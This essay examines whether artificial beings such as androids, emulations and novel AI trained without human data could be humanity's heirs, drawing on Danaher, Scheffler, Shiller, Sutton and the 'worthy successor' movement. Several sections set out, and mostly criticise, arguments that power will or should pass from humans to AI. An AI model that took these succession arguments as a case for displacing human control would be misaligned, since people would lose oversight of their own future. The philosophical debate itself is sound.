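The argument depends mostly on step 4, which claims that artificial offspring are a credible route to a collective afterlife and that they may be a better route than children. The first claim would be enough for the last generation in the infertile world, because they could no longer have children.

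The rest of us may not need the second claim either. Suppose that humanity has an 80% chance of lasting as long as we need it to, and that artificial offspring would independently have a 50% chance. The chance that at least one of them lasts is then 1 − (0.2 × 0.5), or 90%, so even a less reliable second route is worth having. But building it could damage the first. If making the machines cut humanity's own chance to 60%, the total would fall back to 80% and we would have gained nothing. Danaher accepts that smarter-than-human robots might threaten us, and answers that we should proceed gradually and carefully.

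### Genes or a shared outlook

The first claim depends on Danaher's wider definition of the collective afterlife, which replaces the human beings in Scheffler's definition with "human-like beings" living in conditions roughly like ours.

Danaher defends the proposal by appealing to the infertility scenario. People in that scenario would despair over the absence of strangers' children, not just their own descendants, so what matters must be something that past and future people generally have in common. Danaher finds it implausible that this is membership of a species. He thinks it is more likely to be a way of life, which includes similar ways of thinking, values and projects, and a willingness to preserve and build on knowledge and art. If so, our genes don't matter, and a machine could fully share that way of life.

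The infertility scenario suggests that having one's own descendants isn't essential, but it can't settle whether the species matters, because it removes both the human species and everyone who shares our outlook. To separate the two, we would need a case in which the outlook survives and the species doesn't. Scheffler's case of a new nonhuman species comes close, and his guess about it goes against Danaher's view, since he thinks the survival of human beings matters to us over and above shared values.

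Metz (2016), in *Reasons of Meaning to Abhor the End of the Human Race*, gives another reason for doubt. He argues that our attachment to humanity, more than any contribution we make to it, justifies caring so much about its fate. A widow may be glad that a neighbour looks after her husband's roses, but the neighbour doesn't replace her husband. If Metz is right, machines that carried on all our projects might make up for only part of the loss of humanity. They would make up for more of it if we could also become attached to them. Danaher says that artificial offspring's willingness to form relationships with their makers might be an advantage but perhaps isn't a prerequisite. Metz's view suggests that this willingness is more important than Danaher allows.

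Danaher says little else in support of the first claim, because he thinks it follows fairly easily from his definitions. It does follow, but someone who cares about the human species in particular will reject the definition.

### Heirs that are harder to kill

To show that artificial offspring might be better than children, Danaher adds two conditions to Scheffler's account. A collective afterlife is better if its inhabitants carry on objectively valuable projects, and better if it is less fragile. Machines could have sharper minds than ours, never tire, and be less prone to distraction and weakness of will. They could also leave the earth, which the sun will eventually destroy. People are badly suited to long space journeys because they need air, water and food, and don't live long enough. Speakers in *Why They Disagree* also say that machines that can hibernate and repair themselves would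 be better suited to such journeys, and two of them add that spreading life to other planets makes a single catastrophe less likely to end all of it.

Danaher values this durability partly because of an objection to Scheffler by the philosopher Mark Johnston. In Boston Review, Johnston argues that if our lives need a human future in order to have value, that future must presumably contain valuable lives, not just people who do nothing but appear on reality shows. But the last generation will have no such future, so their lives will lack value. The generation before them will then have no valuable lives after it, so its lives will lack value too, and so on back to us. Human life would be a Ponzi scheme, which can pay out only if new investors keep arriving forever. Johnston concludes that we depend on the future less than Scheffler thinks, because the joy of eating, music or friendship doesn't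 depend on anything coming after it.

Danaher isn't sure the objection works, but he would hedge against it by choosing heirs that might last indefinitely. In an earlier post for the IEET, he favours a simpler answer from the philosopher Antti Kauppinen, who thinks each generation depends only partly on the next. For example, a cure for cancer that helps ten generations is worth finding even if there is no eleventh.

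A toy model shows what this means for durable heirs. Suppose that the value V of a generation's lives is 1 unit of its own plus half the value of the next generation's:

V<sub>n</sub> = 1 + ½V<sub>n+1</sub>

The last generation has a value of 1, the one before it 1.5, and the one before that 1.75. In an endless chain every generation would have a value of 2, and a generation with nine more after it has 99.9% of that. If each generation depended on the next by more than a half, the effect of the chain ending would reach further back, but it would still fade.

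If Kauppinen is right, heirs who last a billion years do hardly more for us than heirs who last a few thousand. If our lives depended on the future in the way Johnston describes, a billion years wouldn't help either, because they would still end. Lasting that long helps only if there is some chance of lasting forever, and Danaher points out that our theories of the universe's fate are incomplete. It matters much more to people alive now that their heirs survive the first few centuries.

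Those centuries might be hard for machines. An android may survive radiation that would kill a person, but people can make more people with little besides food and water, whereas making more androids takes mines, power stations and chip factories. Lavazza and Vilaça think it will be a long time before an AI can meet its own energy needs, unless it can build capable robots from scratch. Machines running similar software might also share a fatal weakness, and Danaher himself imagines a "global computer virus pandemic" wiping them out.

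### Sparing people the harms of procreation

Danaher's other reasons for preferring artificial offspring concern the ethics of having children. Pregnancy burdens women far more than men. Some children inherit painful disorders, and others have parents who don't love them. The philosopher David Benatar argues that coming into existence is always a harm, partly because life contains more suffering than we notice. Danaher doesn't endorse this, but he thinks we should allow for the possibility that Benatar is right. A machine need never be cold or hungry, and a painless warning signal could replace pain. The machine might also live indefinitely, or at least die without the usual suffering.

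Lal is a rather awkward example for Danaher here. Shortly before she dies, she tells the ship's counsellor that she is afraid, and the fear turns out to be a symptom of the fault that kills her. Danaher accepts that artificial offspring might have problems. The first ones would probably have many, and their makers would be responsible for every design choice that led to those problems.

These benefits also depend on people having fewer biological children. Danaher says that he doesn't want to end biological reproduction and that it could continue alongside the creation of artificial offspring. But then women would still bear the burdens of pregnancy, and children would still inherit disorders, unless people chose to build androids instead of having babies. Shiller goes further, arguing that if artificial creatures would have better lives than ours, we should engineer our own extinction so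 that they can have the planet's resources. Danaher can resist this conclusion because his argument is about what gives meaning to our lives, and few people would find their lives more meaningful if they arranged to be the last generation.

### Whether they would feel anything, or want what we want

Some critics will object that artificial offspring might not be sentient. Danaher replies that nobody can observe another person's consciousness either. We infer it from how people behave and from their likeness to ourselves, and we could do the same with machines. He thinks we should be no more troubled by the possibility that machines feel nothing than by the possibility that all future humans will be *philosophical zombies*, beings that act exactly as we do but have no experiences.

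The two possibilities are not equally worrying. When a baby cries, we know that she has the same kind of brain as we do and that nobody trained her to seem upset. An android's makers would have designed it to act like a person, so it would probably cry convincingly whether or not it felt anything. Respondents to Caviola and Saad's survey expected human-like behaviour and emotional attachment to persuade many people that digital minds exist. Their median forecast was that 60% of citizens would believe in them ten years after somebody created the first one. But the same behaviour could persuade people just as well if no digital minds existed. If Erler is right that a world of unconscious achievers would contain little value, we could lose most of what we wanted from our heirs by wrongly inferring that they were conscious. Danaher's reply is more convincing for an emulation, which would resemble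 us in its mental organisation as well as its behaviour.

Another objection comes from research on *embodied cognition*, which suggests that our bodies shape how we think and what we value. Danaher replies that engineers could give androids bodies that interact with the world much as ours do. He adds that the projects he considers most important, which are the pursuit of knowledge, the creation of art and the relief of suffering, don't seem to require a biological body. He also argues that if the machines did lose some of our values, they might make up for it by succeeding at projects at which we have failed.

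The second answer works well for knowledge, since a proof doesn't depend on what its reader is made of. It works less well for art, much of which is about desire, ageing and the death of parents. Beings who had never been in pain would have to take our word for how bad suffering is, though they could still care about it, as people who will never give birth can care about making childbirth safer. But their outlook would be further from ours than Danaher's definition suggests.

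Danaher also considers the worry that artificial offspring are too far off to help anyone now alive. He answers that nobody has to live to see the first ones, as long as humanity commits itself to making them and is likely to succeed. Humanity has not made that commitment. In the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience survey, Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues (2024) found that 69% of American adults supported a ban on sentient AI in 2023.

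### The doomed androids

One objection to Danaher's proposal is that his artificial offspring would be too safe. Scheffler argues that many of our values make sense only for vulnerable creatures, so beings without our frailties might not value things as we do. Danaher replies that androids could still have accidents, lose power or come under attack. He then reruns Scheffler's thought experiment with androids in place of people. Suppose the next generation consists entirely of beings like Data, who share many of our hopes, and that a meteor or a computer virus will destroy them all thirty days after your death. Danaher expects this to cause about as much despair as the original case, and concludes that we can be equally invested in a future of artificial beings.

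But people can be horrified by a massacre without regarding the victims as their heirs. Suppose you learned that every dog on earth would die thirty days after you. You would probably be very upset, but you wouldn't decide that there was no longer any point in studying history, because you never expected dogs to read what you wrote about it.

Danaher uses the asteroid version of the thought experiment, which is the worst at telling these reactions apart. Scheffler turned to infertility because the asteroid kills people, as Danaher himself explains earlier in the paper. *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) shows how much difference the killing can make. Participants compared a world with no catastrophe, one in which 80% of humanity dies and one in which everybody dies. They were asked which step was worse, from no deaths to 80% or from 80% to everyone. Only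 23% of the British participants chose the second step, in which humanity loses its future. When the catastrophe left people unable to have children instead of killing them, 47% did. Among Americans the figure rose only from 19% to 29%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Schubert and colleagues conclude that people concentrate on the victims when they think about extinction.

People have other reasons for thinking extinction bad. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) reports surveys in which the most popular were the loss of all human progress, our duty to protect future generations, and the pain of those who die. Someone thinking about Danaher's androids could have any of these in mind. If you had been counting on the androids to finish your proof, their destruction would upset you for their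 sake and your own, and the test can't show how much of your dismay is of each kind.

A better test would start in the infertile world, where no one dies early, and add the androids. They would live long lives after us and build others like themselves. We would then ask whether people go back to work.

A mathematician might well find her work worthwhile again, since the androids will want to know whether her conjecture is true. A cancer researcher wouldn't, at least not for the androids' sake, because they don't get cancer. Danaher counts their robustness in their favour, but it makes cancer research useless to them. For a violin maker, the answer would depend on whether the androids like music. Someone who had hoped to be a parent might be glad to bring up a child like Lal, but would get little from androids who arrived as adults. So the androids would probably restore much of what infertility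 took away, though less than human children would, and much less for some people than for others. This conclusion is weaker than Danaher's, but it would still give the last generation a strong reason to build them.

### Nurses and successors

Scheffler may seem to have rejected artificial successors already. In *The Importance of the Collective Afterlife for Human Values*, Blumenthal-Barby asks how different from humans our successors could be and still console us, and notes that Scheffler "envisions caregiver robots and doesn't think that would suffice".

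But Scheffler brings in the robots only to rule out selfish worry about old age as the explanation for people's despair. That worry could spread to everyone, since the youngest would have nobody to nurse them and might be less willing to look after their own elders, who might in turn neglect theirs. (He adds in a note that he thought he was writing science fiction until he learned that Toyota was planning robotic nurses.)

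Scheffler argues that comfort in old age is no substitute for a future, but robots could still be that future. He doesn't consider what the robot nurses would do after their last patient dies. He discusses nonhuman successors only in the next note, where he allows that the new species might provide some consolation.

The same machine could be both a nurse and a successor. Suppose one of the robots looks after the violin maker for ten years and, after her death, picks up the half-finished cello because it wants to hear what the instrument will sound like. That robot has become her successor, but it would only ever have been a nurse if it had gone on changing the sheets on her empty bed.

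People might be tempted to keep even capable androids as servants. Danaher considers the objection that we would treat manufactured beings as products, and replies that we don't think less of children whose parents used fertility treatment or selected an embryo. In his view, how we ought to treat someone depends on what they are like now, not on how they came to exist. That is a good reason not to treat androids as property, though their owners might still do so. If the violin maker owned an android, somebody else would inherit it along with her tools and unsold violins.

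### How different they may be

The two claims in step 4 conflict, because artificial offspring have to be like us to be our heirs at all but unlike us to be better heirs than our children. Danaher tries to limit the conflict with a proviso that he calls very important for the argument, though he puts it in a footnote. The proviso is that the offspring must not differ drastically from us. Their abilities should fall within the normal human range or slightly beyond it, so that they can improve on our projects but are still similar enough to us to care about those projects.

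Some of the advantages Danaher describes are hard to fit inside that limit. A being that never tires, need not feel pain and might live for ever is more than slightly beyond the human range. Even Data, who calculates far faster than any person, seems to exceed it. Danaher's reasoning suggests that outlook matters more than ability, so a very fast thinker who loved our music would be a better heir than a slow one who didn't. He limits ability because he fears that great differences in it would change what the offspring care about.

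Biologically enhancing human children would be one way to stay close to humanity, and critics say that Danaher ignores it. Such children could be healthier and longer-lived than we are, though in the infertile world there would be no children to enhance. Danaher answers that children enhanced enough to escape our frailties would in effect be artificial offspring too. He also argues that altering a human body is riskier than building a new being, because the body is a delicately balanced product of evolution that we don't fully understand. The first answer is mostly about terminology. An enhanced child could still have human parents and grow up in a human family, which would make it easier to believe that she would share our outlook. The second answer is stronger, but it does not address the doubt that a new being would share that outlook at all.

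Some of the other candidates meet Danaher's conditions better than others. An emulation running at ordinary speed in a decent virtual world would meet them easily. Hanson's kilo-ems would have human minds, but at a thousand times our speed they would hardly live in conditions like ours. A replica could meet the conditions through its behaviour alone, though doubts about its consciousness would remain. A language model that only answers questions has no projects of its own, and one that cares mainly about its score has the wrong projects. The proviso excludes any superintelligence, however kind, and any novel AI that is indifferent to what we care about. But Danaher asks only that artificial offspring share our outlook and doesn't say that they must get it from us, so a novel AI of roughly human ability that came to love mathematics and music independently would qualify.

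## Machines designed without a human model

Nobody has built a novel AI that came to share our outlook independently. But researchers have built a machine that arrived at many human ideas about the board game Go without learning any of them from people. In Go, two players place black and white stones on a grid and try to surround territory.

### Two ways to learn Go

AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol four games to one in March 2016. According to the Queensland Brain Institute's *Google AlphaGo Zero masters the game in three days*, the original AlphaGo first studied 30 million moves by human experts. Its network learned to predict these moves, much as a language model learns to predict words, and then improved by playing against itself.

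In 2017, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, described a version called AlphaGo Zero that skipped the first stage. Its network looks at a position and gives a probability p for each possible move, along with a guess v at who will win. A search program uses these guesses to look ahead and comes up with better move probabilities, π. The program plays both sides until the game ends with a result z, which is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The computer then adjusts the network to reduce

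penalty = (z − v)² − Σ π log p

where the sum runs over all the moves. (A further small term keeps the network's numbers from growing too large.) The first part penalises bad guesses about the winner. The second is the penalty that language models get for failing to predict an author's next word, except that the program's own search has taken the author's place. As the network improves, so does the search, which gives the network something better to imitate.

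AlphaGo Zero began with random moves and played 4.9 million games against itself in about three days. After 36 hours it was stronger than the version that had beaten Lee Sedol, and after 72 hours it beat that version 100 games to 0. The team also trained a network of the same design on human games. That network predicted human players' moves better, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within a day of training.

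During training, AlphaGo Zero rediscovered much of what people know about Go. After three hours it mostly tried to capture stones, as beginners do. Later it learned how groups of stones live or die, how to open a game and how to finish one. It also found several *joseki*, the standard corner sequences that professionals learn. At 47 hours the one it played most was an invasion of the corner at the 3-3 point, which is common in professional games. It later switched to a previously unknown variation. It was slow to learn ladders, long capturing chases that human beginners learn early.

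People made both AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero, so both descend from us causally. Only AlphaGo also descends from us psychologically, since some of its habits came from human players. AlphaGo Zero got the rules, the scoring and the symmetries of the board from people, but it found the corner sequences because they are good play for anyone under those rules.

A novel AI would probably develop mathematics similar to ours, because any machine that counts things could discover prime numbers. It would be much less likely to share our music. The beauty of a violin's tone depends on human ears and on centuries of listening to particular instruments, so a machine that had never learned from us could study the spruce used in violins for years without wanting to make it sound that way.

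### The case for leaving human data behind

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, thinks AI in general should follow AlphaGo Zero's example. He and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that developers are running out of human data good enough to improve a strong system, and that the data can't contain discoveries nobody has made. An AI trained on the ideas of 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits, and it would have needed experiments to learn that this was wrong.

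Human judges also limit what a system can learn, since it can't learn a strategy that they fail to appreciate. Silver and Sutton prefer what they call *grounded* rewards, which come from an action's consequences. For example, somebody would bake a cake and report how it tasted, rather than have an expert assess the recipe on paper. They want agents to learn this way over long lives, and expect them to develop ways of reasoning that don't depend on human language.

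Learning from experience can still include learning from people. Silver and Sutton mention that a dog learns entirely from experience, but that human company is part of that experience. An AI that spent years finding out which cakes people enjoy would learn something about people, and might pick up some of their tastes. Other systems learn from both human data and experience. DeepMind's AlphaProof started with about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians and then generated a hundred million more. An AI's novelty is therefore partly a matter of degree.

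Silver has since left DeepMind and founded Ineffable Intelligence, a London company that raised $1.1 billion in April 2026. *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (Kahn, 2026) calls this the largest seed investment ever made in Europe. *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, by Huang and Lin, two of the company's investors, describes the plan as "No pre-training. No imitation." According to WIRED's *The Man Behind AlphaGo Thinks AI Is Taking the Wrong Path*, Silver intends to put agents in simulated worlds, where they would learn to pursue goals and cooperate, and researchers could watch how they treat less intelligent agents.

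FutureSearch's *How Long Will David Silver's Ineffable Intelligence Stay Dark?* (2026) found no paper, demonstration or benchmark result from the company, and its median forecast for the first one is February 2028. Silver thinks language models will fail to reach superintelligence because they learn from human intelligence instead of building their own. For now, though, the most capable general systems were all first trained on human writing, and the clearest examples of novel AI are still game-playing programs.

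Huang and Lin hope that Silver's system will rediscover language, science and mathematics before going beyond them. But there is no reason to expect a machine that reinvented language to arrive at one of ours. If it came across the violin maker's notes, it would have to decipher them as an archaeologist would.

### Moravec's children and Hanson's descendants

The idea that such machines could be our children is older than any of these systems. Its best-known version is in the roboticist Hans Moravec's book *Mind Children* (1988). Moravec expects intelligent robots to work for us for a while and then, like grown children, leave to seek their own fortunes while humanity fades away. This doesn't distress him. He thinks culture has long been evolving faster than genes, and that machines could carry it on without us. He also thinks little need be lost, because the robots could remember almost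 everything about us and would benefit from doing so.

Moravec talks of robots as our children, but his reassurance depends much more on their sharing our culture than on our having made them. If they forgot us entirely, they would still be our creations, but he would have no reason to say that little had been lost. AlphaGo Zero raises doubt about whether remembering us would benefit them. A larger version of it, trained for 40 days without human games, beat AlphaGo Master by 89 games to 11. Master had much the same design but had started from human games. In Go, at least, a machine could do without everything people had learned. Intelligent robots might keep our records anyway, since storage is cheap, but Moravec hopes for more than that.

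Robin Hanson, who once predicted a society of emulations, has also defended AI more broadly as a kind of descendant. In essays such as *Most AI Fear Is Future Fear* (2023), he argues that much of the worry about AI is worry about change. Our biological descendants would also develop values we find strange, especially if their culture changed quickly, and we don't usually think this entitles us to prevent them from existing. He also expects AI to resemble us in many ways, because companies are building it to fill jobs and social roles designed for people.

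Hanson's case also relies mainly on shared culture, so it works better for a language model than for a machine raised alone in a simulation. A company could still train the simulation-raised machine to do a human job, which would require the machine to learn some human ways, but it would learn them as an outsider who needs them for work.

His comparison with biological descendants is effective against people who reject AI only because its values would differ from ours, but less so against Scheffler, whose preference for human beings never depended on their sharing our values.

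### Sutton's argument for succession

Sutton goes further than Hanson and holds that AI will succeed us whether we like it or not. He gave his reasons in a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel:

1. No government or organisation speaks for all of humanity, and there is no consensus about how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at human-level intelligence.
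4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

He concludes that power will pass to AI or to people augmented by it. The fourth step is the least secure, since the most intelligent people seldom run countries, though a much larger gap in intelligence might matter more. But even if all four steps are right, they show only what will happen. Patel accepted the argument and still wanted to know which kind of succession we would get. The last generation in the infertile world can also be certain of what is coming, but that doesn't console them.

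Sutton welcomes the change for separate reasons. He sees it as a great stage in the history of the universe, in which beings that copy themselves give way to designed beings. He says people will understand the minds they design, whereas they can have children without understanding how intelligence works. This fits badly with the warning in his paper with Silver that moving away from human ways of thinking may make AI harder to interpret. AlphaGo Zero, for example, came to favour a corner sequence that nobody had designed, although DeepMind's engineers had designed its training.

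He also thinks we should be proud of these minds, and that we can choose whether to regard them as our offspring. This pride rests on causal descent, because we take pride in what we have made, but people would not share it equally. An engineer who had spent her life on learning algorithms could see her work continue in a novel AI, while a violin maker who had no part in building it would have only the pride that people take in a compatriot's gold medal.

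The idea that we can choose our offspring is partly right, because adoptive parents do so, but their decision only starts a relationship that they build over many years. If the last generation merely decided to call a distant machine their child, they would get little more from it than from the drug in Scheffler's example, which makes people believe that humanity will go on.

Patel objected that kinship isn't enough, since the Nazis were human and we would be horrified to learn that future people would be Nazis. He suggested giving AI good values, such as honesty, as we try to do with children. Sutton asked whether there are any values that everyone can agree on. Patel didn't think so, but said that this doesn't stop parents from giving their children a good education. Sutton then suggested that change should be voluntary. It is hard to see how succession could be both inevitable and voluntary,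 at least for those who would refuse it.

Sutton also makes a moral argument. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?* reports his view that treating powerful AI systems as slaves would be unethical. He may well be right if they are conscious. But this argument rests on what the machines are like and would apply equally to visitors from another planet, so we could owe the machines freedom without regarding them as our heirs.

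### Shiller's better lives

Derek Shiller's argument for replacing humanity relies entirely on the heirs' merits. He assumes that we will be able to make artificial minds with any morally relevant trait we choose, including consciousness, and that we could fairly easily leave out human failings such as cruelty and age-related decline.

Most people accept that it would be wrong to enrich ourselves by ruining the climate for later generations. They accept this even though our choices also affect who is born, so the victims would owe their existence to the policy that harmed them. Shiller argues that if we have reason not to make the future much worse for a small gain, we also have reason to make it much better for a small sacrifice. Since our choices affect who exists, neither principle can be about harming or helping particular individuals. Both must compare how well whoever exists will live,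 and Shiller sees no good reason to count losses in that comparison but not gains.

Once artificial creatures could live much better lives than ours and use resources more efficiently, the principle favours creating them in our place. Suppose that a human life scores 60 on a scale of well-being, and an artificial life scores 90 while needing a tenth of the resources. The land and energy that support a thousand people could then support ten thousand artificial creatures, raising total well-being from 60,000 to 900,000. Shiller doesn't commit to adding up well-being in this way, but the example shows why efficiency strengthens his case.

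He doesn't want anyone to be killed or forced. Humanity would dwindle over several generations, and people who wanted children could still have them. He leaves open whether we would be obliged to do this or whether it would just be the decent thing. He replies to those who say that imperfection gives life depth that we could give the creatures whatever imperfections were good for them, and that we are unlikely to have ended up with the ideal amount of misery by luck. If human beings are valuable for the sake of diversity, he thinks a few small communities would be enough.

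Shiller's argument does not require the creatures to descend from us, though he calls them our progeny. If aliens offered to fill the earth with equally happy creatures of their own, and if we had to give up just as much, total welfare would be the same, and so would his reason for making room. Those creatures would not need to know that we had existed, or care about anything we had cared about.

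His argument therefore concerns welfare, specifically which future population would have the best lives, whereas Scheffler asks what people alive now need from the future. These questions can have different answers. It might be good for the universe that blissful strangers will have the planet after us, yet learning this might give a historian no reason to finish her book.

Scheffler's question does bear on Shiller's argument in one place, because the principle applies only when we would lose comparatively little. If the afterlife conjecture is right, the last human generations could lose a lot. Shiller says they need not despair, since they would have one another and their artificial progeny for company. But Scheffler's last generation has company too, including robots, and he thinks they would despair anyway. Whether the progeny would help depends on whether the last humans could see them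 as heirs, which high well-being scores don't guarantee.

Shiller could reply that a utopia that might never end would far outweigh even a miserable century for the last humans. That is a serious reply if we accept his way of comparing populations, but he would be conceding that those humans might get nothing from the future they suffered for.

Shiller adds that sceptics can treat his paper as a *reductio*, an argument whose unacceptable conclusion shows that one of its premises is false. He suggests three premises they might reject: that we can create artificial minds and know that we have done so, that our value is replaceable, and that we owe future generations much. Someone persuaded by Scheffler could instead accept that the artificial creatures would live better lives, but deny that better lives are the only thing we have reason to want from the future.

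### Worthy successors

A looser movement asks which machines would deserve to take over. Its main organiser is Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher who hosts a podcast called The Trajectory. In his essay *A Worthy Successor*, he describes an intelligence so capable and so morally valuable that we would gladly let it, rather than humanity, determine the future of life. Above all, he thinks it must be conscious and must keep developing new powers and new kinds of value, a capacity he calls autopoiesis. Faggella writes in the show notes in *A State-Space of Positive Posthuman Futures* that his interviews explore which posthuman intelligences "deserve to steer the future beyond humanity".

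Sutton was the series' second guest, in The Trajectory's *Humanity Never Had Control in the First Place* (2024). The astronomer Martin Rees appeared later, in *If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside*. According to the show notes, Rees thinks the real tragedy would be wasting the chance of a far more diverse future, not losing our species. Faggella doesn't treat every takeover as a success, and his January interview with NonZero Newsletter (2026) covers kinds of succession to avoid.

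Faggella's argument, like Shiller's, rests on the heirs' merits, although he cares about more than happiness. His first condition rules out systems that achieve things without being conscious, such as the AlphaZero-style systems Erler imagined. But a successor could meet both conditions and still have no more connection to us than the aliens' creatures would.

A successor's great merit could even make the connection harder to form. Danaher wants artificial offspring to stay close to the human range of ability so that they will care about our projects. They would also need a use for what we leave them. A mathematician in the infertile world might keep working on a proof if her successors could build on it, but probably not if they could find a better one in seconds without reading hers. AlphaGo Zero became stronger than any human player without studying human games, and a worthy successor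 might get as little from everything else we had done.

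## Whether it matters that the heirs come from us

A successor with no use for anything we left would still exist because of us. All the candidates have this causal descent from humanity, and they differ only in the other two relations:

| Candidate | Did humans produce it? | Does its mind derive from human minds? | Would it carry on what humans value? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emulation | Yes | Yes, almost entirely from one person | Probably, if it can go on learning |
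| Replica | Yes | Partly, from the records of one person | Probably, though perhaps without experiencing it |
| Language model | Yes | Partly, from the writing of millions | It has the knowledge, but training may give it other aims |
| Danaher's artificial offspring | Yes | Not necessarily | Yes, by definition |
| Novel AI | Yes | No | Perhaps mathematics, probably not music |

Every candidate has a yes in the first column, so comparing them cannot show whether it matters that people made them. The new species in Scheffler's footnote cannot show this either. He leaves its origin open, and it might differ from us in many other ways, any of which could explain why it would console us less than human descendants would. To find out whether origin matters by itself, we need to compare beings that differ only in origin.

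### Androids, strangers and finders

No such beings exist, so the test has to be imaginary. Suppose the last generation in the infertile world learns that one of three populations will flourish after it. The members of all three are conscious and about as clever as we are. They prove theorems, play string instruments and look after their sick.

- The *androids* are machines that people built. They inherit our libraries and workshops and carry on our work.
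- The *strangers* evolved on another planet and never hear of us.
- The *finders* come from the same planet as the strangers, but one of their ships reaches the earth after we are gone. They learn to read our records and carry on our work.

People designed the androids without a human model, and the androids' outlook came to resemble ours by luck, as the aliens' did. If people had modelled the androids on humans, the androids would also descend from us psychologically, which is a separate matter.

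The strangers would help the last generation very little. A planet like theirs may already exist, and many people believe one does, but hardly anyone treats this as a reason to worry less about human extinction.

The finders are the same sort of beings as the strangers, but they would do much more. A mathematician with half a proof could write it out clearly and put it somewhere dry, because it might save a finder years of work. The violin maker would also have a reason to finish her notes on the cello. If the strangers wanted the mathematician's theorem, they would have to prove it from scratch, and her half would make no difference to them. We made neither group, so the improvement must come from how the finders use what we leave.

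The androids and the finders both carry on our work, but we made only the androids. Many people would prefer the androids, though mostly for reasons other than our having made them. The androids are already here, while the finders might arrive after damp had destroyed the records. The last generation could also get to know the androids. These advantages disappear if the finders arrive forty years early, move in next door and learn to make violins from the violin maker herself. It is then hard to see any reason to prefer the androids, apart from our pride in having made them.

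In Boston Review's *Death and the Afterlife*, Johnston gives a reason to be cautious about tests like this. He imagines belonging to an infertile tribe that makes up half of humanity and having to choose between the lives of its present members and several more generations of everybody else. He doesn't know what he would choose, and he suspects that people tend to flatter themselves when they predict their own choices in such cases. He concludes that imaginary cases become unreliable at about the point where the options are matched closely enough for a fair test. This is a serious worry for the comparison between the androids and the early finders, which is close, but less so for the one between the finders and the strangers, where the gap is much wider.

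### Links in a chain

Scheffler's idea that each human life has its place in a chain of generations might also favour the androids. He imagines a historian in the infertile world who loses confidence in his planned research on Bulgarian military history. Scheffler is tempted to say that the historian has discovered that the value of his research depended on its place in an ongoing human history. The androids could be the next link in that history, since people made them, as each generation makes the next, whereas the finders would come from a different chain.

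But the historian needs readers, and being made by humans doesn't make anyone interested in Bulgaria. An android who didn't care about the past would leave his book unread, while someone who found our records and was trying to understand them might be desperate for it. A gap between us and those readers need not matter much either. Nobody could read Egyptian hieroglyphs for some 1,400 years, and then the scribes had readers again, in countries they had never heard of.

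The wish for a personalized relation to the future, one in which you would still feel at home socially if you came back, also seems to favour the androids. With the finders, you might feel like a Roman among classicists, who would be eager to meet you but wouldn't know quite how you spoke. You would feel more at home with the androids because they had grown up in your street. If they had been made in a factory on the moon and had learned about us from a copy of our libraries, you would be as foreign to them as to the finders.

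Metz's view is less favorable to the finders. He reads Scheffler as saying that we care about humanity's future mainly because meaning in our lives depends on contributing to it. Many of Scheffler's commentators reply that benefiting ourselves and the people we already love is enough for meaning. Metz keeps Scheffler's conclusion but bases it on our attachment to humanity.

This explanation fits some people much better than the one about unfinished work. A retired bus driver with no projects left to finish may find the infertile world as unbearable as the violin maker does. If he has lost the future of something he was attached to, the arrival of scholarly aliens will not restore it.

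However, people also become attached to what they haven't made, such as spouses, football clubs and cities they move to, and a sperm donor may feel nothing for the children he has fathered. Metz's view therefore gives us a reason to prefer human beings, to whom we are already attached, to any newcomers. It gives us much less reason to prefer newcomers we made to others. After forty years of living beside the early finders, people might well be more attached to them than to newly built androids.

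### Adopted children, students and monks

Danaher's point that people in the infertile world would despair over the absence of strangers' children also counts against the view that descent matters. So do adoption and teaching. A couple who adopt a daughter don't feel that their family ends with them, and a violin maker's apprentice does more to continue her work than a son who became an accountant. A monastery can last for a thousand years even though its monks aren't descended from one another.

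This argument has a gap, because the adopted daughter, the apprentice and the monks all came from other human beings. Someone could consistently hold that it doesn't matter which people produce the next generation, as long as some people do. Similarly, a farming family might not mind which cousin gets the farm but still refuse to sell it to an outsider.

But a defender of descent then has to explain why it should matter so much whether we produced our heirs when we look beyond our species, given how little it matters among humans. Families and countries that care about their own future often let outsiders in. If the farming family runs out of close relatives, it may well prefer to leave the farm to a neighbour's daughter who has worked the fields since she was twelve than to a property developer who shares a great-grandfather with them. The finders who learn violin making are rather like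 the neighbour's daughter.

Fanciullo makes a broader objection in *Why prevent human extinction?*, where he argues against the idea that humanity's existence has value of its own beyond the welfare of future people. If he is right, descent has no such value to preserve. But by the same standard, the finders would be no better than the strangers, whose lives go equally well. That may be correct from an impartial point of view, but it doesn't explain why the violin maker would write up her notes for one group and not the other.

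In *On becoming extinct*, Lenman (2002) argues that, from an impersonal point of view, it doesn't matter exactly when humanity disappears. But people want successors who will think about them and their work, and he considers this wish a potentially central and virtuous part of an ethical life, although people can take it too far.

### What has to be handed over

Successors could think about us and our work even if we hadn't made them. This suggests a middle position, on which the better heir of two beings with equally good minds and pursuits is the one that takes up what we leave. If both take it up, it doesn't matter who built them.

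The three groups leave out a being that we made but that continues none of our work. Suppose engineers build a conscious machine that is as clever and as fond of music as the others, and leave it every book, score and laboratory notebook on earth. It never opens any of them. It uses the violin maker's spruce as insulation and invents its own instruments. It also proves its own theorems, one of which happens to be the one the mathematician was working on.

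If it mattered much that humans produced the heir, this machine would clearly be a better heir than the strangers. But apart from its engineers, who could be proud of it, hardly anyone in the last generation would get more from the machine than from the strangers. Neither would have any use for the mathematician's half-proof or read the historian's work. Some people might even prefer the strangers, who would perhaps have liked the cello if they had known about it.

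The machine satisfies Johnston's condition that the future must contain valuable lives, since it enjoys its music and does excellent mathematics. A valuable future is evidently not enough to give us an heir.

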